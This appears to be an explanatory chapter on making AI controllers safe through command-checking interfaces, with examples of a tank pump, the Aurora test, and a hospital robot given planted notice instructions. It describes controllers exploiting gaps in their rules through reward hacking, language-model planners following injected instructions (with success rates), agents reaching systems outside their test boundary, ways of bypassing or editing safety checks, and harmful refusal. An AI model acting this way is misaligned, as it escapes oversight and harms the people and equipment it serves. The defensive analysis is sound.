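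This check can miss a frozen gauge if the inflow is close to demand. Suppose the controller requests 8 litres per second while demand is 4. The level rises from 2.0 to 3.0 metres in just over four minutes, but the check can't detect this from a constant reading, because demand might also have been 8. The Lufthansa sensors also froze at a plausible value and caused trouble only once the aircraft's speed had changed.

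A mode for degraded sensing needs a safe way to run the plant with less information. A ground robot can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying. Alternate law gives the pilots more authority when the computers can no longer protect the aircraft reliably, which is reasonable because pilots are trained to fly without the protection. Giving an unverified AI controller the same authority would remove the guarantee. The degraded mode should pass control to a fallback controller or a person, and the AI system should have no command that switches the interface off.

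## Harm done with permitted commands

Even with an exact plant model, an accurate gauge and a pump that responds at once, an interface blocks only the harms its safety rule covers. The tank's rule covers only the water level, so a controller can keep the level between 1.0 and 3.0 metres and still wear out the pump, do a job nobody asked for or work against another machine.

Training can lead a controller to exploit gaps in the limits, just as it can lead it to exploit errors in the plant model. If switching the pump off saves a little electricity, and the reward includes electricity use but not wear, training will favour switching the pump off as often as possible.

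### Starting a pump 180 times an hour

Suppose demand is steady at 6 litres per second and the controller alternates between inflows of 0 and 12. The level stays between 2.00 and 2.06 metres, where the interface permits any inflow from 0 to 20. But the pump starts every 20 seconds, or 180 times an hour, and each start heats and strains its motor. No single command causes the damage, and the gauge doesn't show it before the pump fails.

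Preventing this requires a rule about the pump's history. The interface has to add that history to the state, as shields do when they enforce rules about sequences of events. Here, the added state is a timer and a record of whether the pump is running.

Say the motor tolerates one start every six minutes. The interface can't just refuse a start that comes too early, because the tank may need the water. It has to refuse the stop that would make such a start necessary. If n steps remain until the next permitted start, the level can fall by 0.08n metres in that time, so the interface may permit a stop only if

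h − 0.08n ≥ 1.0.

The controller can stop the pump 110 seconds after starting it if the tank is full, but must wait four minutes if the level is 2.0 metres. The alternating controller tries to stop the pump after 10 seconds, when 35 steps remain, and even a full tank doesn't hold enough water for that. The pump can always keep running instead, because every level in the band permits some inflow.

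With one-centimetre cells, the extra memory increases the number of cells needed to compute the tank's safe set from 200 to about 15,000. The rule also covers only pump starts, so a controller can still alternate between 1 and 11 litres per second without stopping the pump, and the surges may damage the pipes. A limit on how much the flow can change between commands would prevent that, but the designers would have to anticipate the problem.

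### The Aurora generator test

In 2007 Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator by opening and closing a circuit breaker, which are the breaker's ordinary functions. According to EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, the breaker repeatedly reconnected the generator to the grid while the two were out of step, and the mechanical stress damaged the generator.

Operators routinely open and close breakers. Closing a breaker between a generator and the grid is dangerous only when the two are out of step, so a rule that ignores this condition permits harmful commands as well as harmless ones. Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability* notes that engineers already knew the danger of connecting equipment out of step. The Aurora test drew attention to the possibility that somebody might do it on purpose, which existing protection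 did not cover.

The remedy was a device that detects the condition and disconnects the equipment before the stress builds up. Each cost less than a few thousand dollars, according to Power Magazine, but only two utilities were installing them when the article appeared. Engineers disagreed about whether the devices would work reliably in every case.

### Two controllers on one tank

Suppose a second AI controller runs a second pump that feeds the same tank. Each pump has its own interface, whose limit is set as if the other pump were off. At 2.9 metres, each interface permits 14 litres per second. If both controllers request that much and demand is 4 litres per second, the level rises to 3.14 metres, even though each interface has enforced its own limit correctly.

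Neither interface can solve this by treating the other pump as a disturbance. If the other pump may deliver anything up to 20 litres per second, the level can rise by 16 centimetres in a step even with the first pump off, and the safe set is empty. The interfaces have to share a limit on the total,

8 − 100(h − 1.0) ≤ u₁ + u₂ ≤ 4 + 100(3.0 − h),

where u₁ and u₂ are the two inflows. The levels that satisfy this condition at every step form a *joint safe set*, one computed for all the controllers together.

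A single interface can check both requests against the shared limit. Alternatively, the designer can assign half the limit to each pump in advance, so that at 2.9 metres each may deliver up to 7 litres per second. The two interfaces then don't need to communicate, but half the allowance goes unused when one pump is idle. Each interface also depends on the other pump delivering its share. At 1.0 metre, each pump has to deliver at least 4 litres per second. If one fails while demand is 8 litres per second and the other delivers only its minimum, the level drops by 4 centimetres per step.

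Controllers can also conflict because they protect different things. Suppose an energy controller keeps a building's electrical load within its limit by cutting power to the pump for half an hour at a time. With demand at 8, even a full tank falls below its band after 250 seconds without the pump. A designer who analysed the two systems together would find this before connecting them, and could limit the length of the cuts or install a larger tank.

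Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem inside a single machine in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, a survey of attacks and failures in robots. Goals, movement planning, low-level control and contact with people each have their own safety constraints, and actions that satisfy each constraint locally can combine into unsafe behaviour over time. They conclude that safety is not compositional, meaning that safe parts don't add up to a safe whole. This is true of harms that arise between separate rules, but it is too strong for harms the safe set covers, because the induction proof shows that a run made up of permitted steps is safe.

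A joint safe set covers only the controllers its designer knew about. If a contractor later connects a portable pump, someone has to recalculate the set.

### Safe tasks that nobody authorised

A hospital robot is carrying medicine to Nurse Station 101 when its camera captures a printed notice that the station is closed and all packages should go to Station 103. The language model that plans the robot's route changes the destination to Station 103. The robot drives there without hitting anyone or exceeding any speed limit, so a filter that checks physical safety would not intervene.

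Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, use this example to separate safety from authorisation. Let S(s, a) equal 1 if action a is physically safe in state s, and let Π(s, t) be the set of actions that the operator has authorised in that state at time t. The robot carries out an action only if

S(s, a) = 1 and a ∈ Π(s, t).

An action runs only if it passes two independent gates, one checking that it is safe and the other that it is authorised. The whole sequence of actions is therefore safe and authorised as long as both gates are correct.

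The authorised set comes from a signed mission. A program turns the operator's request into a record that names the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, the numerical limits and an expiry time. The operator confirms this record and signs it digitally. The planner can propose anything, but it can't change the record without the operator's key. Each value in a proposed action also carries a label for its origin, and text read by a camera is not allowed to set a destination. If Station 101 really has closed, the operator signs a new mission. Riskier actions can require more signatures, such as a supervisor's signature to enter a restricted area.

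Chepuri and Srivastava first tested 11 unauthorised actions they had designed to be physically safe. A safety gate alone accepted all 11, as intended. With the authorisation gate added, the system rejected all 11 and still accepted seven legitimate actions.

They then planted false instructions in the observations given to two language models. In half the trials, the instructions came from fixed templates. In the other half, another model revised them after seeing the planner's response.

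| Planner | Instructions | Planner followed them | Gate rejected the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Revised | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Revised | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |

The gate rejected all 109 unauthorised actions, whichever model proposed them. This confirms that the program works, but the same signed missions defined both the violations and the gate's decisions, and no robot or simulator carried out the plans. The large difference between the planners is more informative, because an operator who relied on the model to refuse would have been several times worse off after switching from one to the other.

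The gate also accepted one command it should have rejected. The researchers had meant to let the robot return to base only when its battery was low, but they left that condition out of the mission, so the gate accepted the planner's proposal to return. After they added the condition and replayed the action, the gate rejected it. The operator's signature guarantees only that the robot follows the signed record, which may still name the wrong room or allow far more than the task needs.

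### When refusing is the harmful choice

Rejecting the trip to Station 103 protects the mission, but the patient at Station 101 still needs the medicine. Refusal can also do direct harm. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues) gives the example of an AI system that refuses to steer a car that is approaching an obstacle at high speed.

Researchers tested several safeguards on a simulated car that a language model steered between obstacles. One was a classifier that ended the run if it predicted that the next action would cause a failure. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation stopped before the crash, and a real drive can't be ended that way. The car reached its goal no more often than without a safeguard. Giving the classifier a recovery policy didn't help much either, because it had learned to recognise a collision one step ahead, when it was often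 too late to steer away.

The paper's own safeguard learned to recognise danger and to recover from it at the same time, so it intervened while recovery was still possible. When it did all the steering, the car reached its goal in 77.3 percent of runs and failed in 18.8 percent. A comparable system that received exact positions instead of a text description reached the goal in 85.2 percent and failed in 13.2 percent. Neither system comes with a guarantee. The learned safeguard also overestimated its ability to recover, flagging only 56 percent of the actions after which its recovery policy failed.

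Waiting can be dangerous in software too. In one shopping task, the cart started with seven items costing $469.89, the user's budget was $50, and the agent could remove at most five items before checkout. Blocking the agent would have left the total at $469.89. In one run, a Llama model without the safeguard lowered the total at every step but still ended at $118.98. It could no longer meet the budget after its third removal, a $14.47 item, because even the best two removals after that would have left $50.99. The safeguard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, the same number as GPT-4o without a safeguard.

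The remedy is a stopping action that the designer has verified from every state in which the interface might use it. For the tank, this can be the setpoint rule at 2.0 metres, which keeps running when the AI system stops. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest authorising a few emergency actions in advance, each under narrow conditions. These could include stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe place or calling for help.

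If an emergency stop is always permitted, a hostile controller can use it to keep the robot still forever, so the medicine never arrives even though each stop is safe. A stranger can cause the same harm by repeatedly planting false warnings.

Adding a deadline to the safety rule can help. Alshiekh and colleagues use a definition in which a breach of a safety rule can be recognised at a definite moment and cannot be undone afterwards. "The medicine arrives by 14:30" is such a rule, but "the medicine arrives eventually" is not, because the medicine might still arrive tomorrow. If the robot is 100 metres from the station and moves at 1 metre per second, waiting is no longer a permitted command after 14:28:20.

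The interface can enforce a deadline only if no disturbance within the assumed bound can make the robot late. A locked door or a crowded corridor can delay the robot too long, and once the designer includes these in the bound, the safe set may be empty. The designer then has to arrange another way to deliver the medicine, such as alerting a nurse early enough to bring it on foot.

### Commands that bypass the interface

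Everything so far assumes that the interface checks every command, a principle security engineers call *complete mediation*. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that AI agents had reached systems outside their test boundary.

The tank's controller might be able to bypass its interface in several ways. The pump might accept commands from any computer on the network, or the AI system might hold a maintenance password. The system might be able to recalibrate the gauge or edit the file that stores the limits, in which case the interface would keep checking commands against the wrong numbers. A fault can also remove the restriction, for example if the checking program crashes and the robot's software then passes the planner's output straight to the motors. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore require every action to pass through the check before it reaches the actuators. Their proofs assume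 that an attacker can't inject commands after the check.

The remedy is a single write path, like the one in the air-handling plant. The pump accepts commands only from the interface, and the AI system has no credentials for the pump, the gauge or the interface's settings. An engineer can test this by disconnecting the interface and checking that the AI system can't control the pump, though the test covers only the routes the engineer tries. The single path is also a single point of failure, so the fallback controller has to keep working when the checking program fails.

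An AI system could also do harm through the people it advises. In a further experiment by Pandya and colleagues, the AI system could only advise a driver, played by a second language model, when the driver's intended action looked dangerous. The advice reduced the share of runs that failed from 54.7 to 25.4 percent. When the driver was instructed to listen only to urgent advice, the share fell from 67.8 to 57.1 percent. The drivers were simulated and the advice was meant to help, but an AI system with this kind of influence might also be able to talk an operator into a crash.

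The pump's interface can limit this risk by applying the same checks to commands from people. Operators will sometimes need to exceed the limits, for instance to drain the tank for cleaning. They can do so with a key switch beside the pump, and then safety depends on their judgement and on what the AI system has told them.

### Whether a list of harms is easier to trust

These failures support an objection to restricting commands at all. If a safety rule prevents only the harms its author thought of, writing a complete rule takes the same foresight and judgement that the designer didn't trust the controller to have. A controller with good judgement wouldn't need a rule about pump starts, because it would know that starting a pump 180 times an hour ruins the motor.

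No proof can show that a list of harms is complete, but people other than its author can go through it and look for what is missing, which nobody can do with a neural network's judgement. For each command, an engineer can ask what happens if the controller issues it too early, too late, too often, for too long or not at all, or if another machine acts at the same time. For the tank, these questions lead directly to the worn pump, the surges and the second controller.

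Engineers found the Aurora weakness through this kind of analysis. Perry Pederson, who led the project, writes in Langner's *Aurora revisited by its original project lead* (2014) that those who understood the basic physics knew before the test that it would destroy the generator. The attack was fairly trivial for someone with the right engineering background and access to the equipment, but discovering the weakness took a team of talented engineers a lot of work. His account supports the claim that engineers can find omissions systematically, but it also shows how much work finding one can take. Engineers already knew that connecting a generator out of step by accident was dangerous. Lists of permitted commands written for honest operators therefore need a second review that assumes the controller will choose the worst command on the list.

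Designers can automate part of that reading by training a controller to cause as much harm as possible with permitted commands in a simulator. They can then write a new rule against each harm it finds. But it can find only harms that the simulator measures. If the simulator doesn't track the motor's temperature, switching the pump on and off every 10 seconds will look harmless.

A list is also easier to repair than a model. After the researchers added the missing battery condition, they could replay the same action and confirm that the gate rejected it. The correction will still apply when the operator changes the language model. Retraining a model to avoid one mistake may change its behaviour elsewhere, and its successor may make the mistake again. But knowing about an omission doesn't protect anyone until someone corrects it, as the slow response to Aurora illustrates.

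The designer can also avoid much of the problem by listing what the controller may do rather than what it may not. The hospital robot's mission names one package and one destination, which rules out most unforeseen harms but also unforeseen useful actions. That is acceptable for deliveries, but a household robot or a general office assistant is valuable because its owner doesn't have to list its tasks in advance, so the objection is strongest there. Rules can still exclude particular harms, but the operator has to rely on the controller's judgement to avoid the rest, and needs separate evidence that it can.
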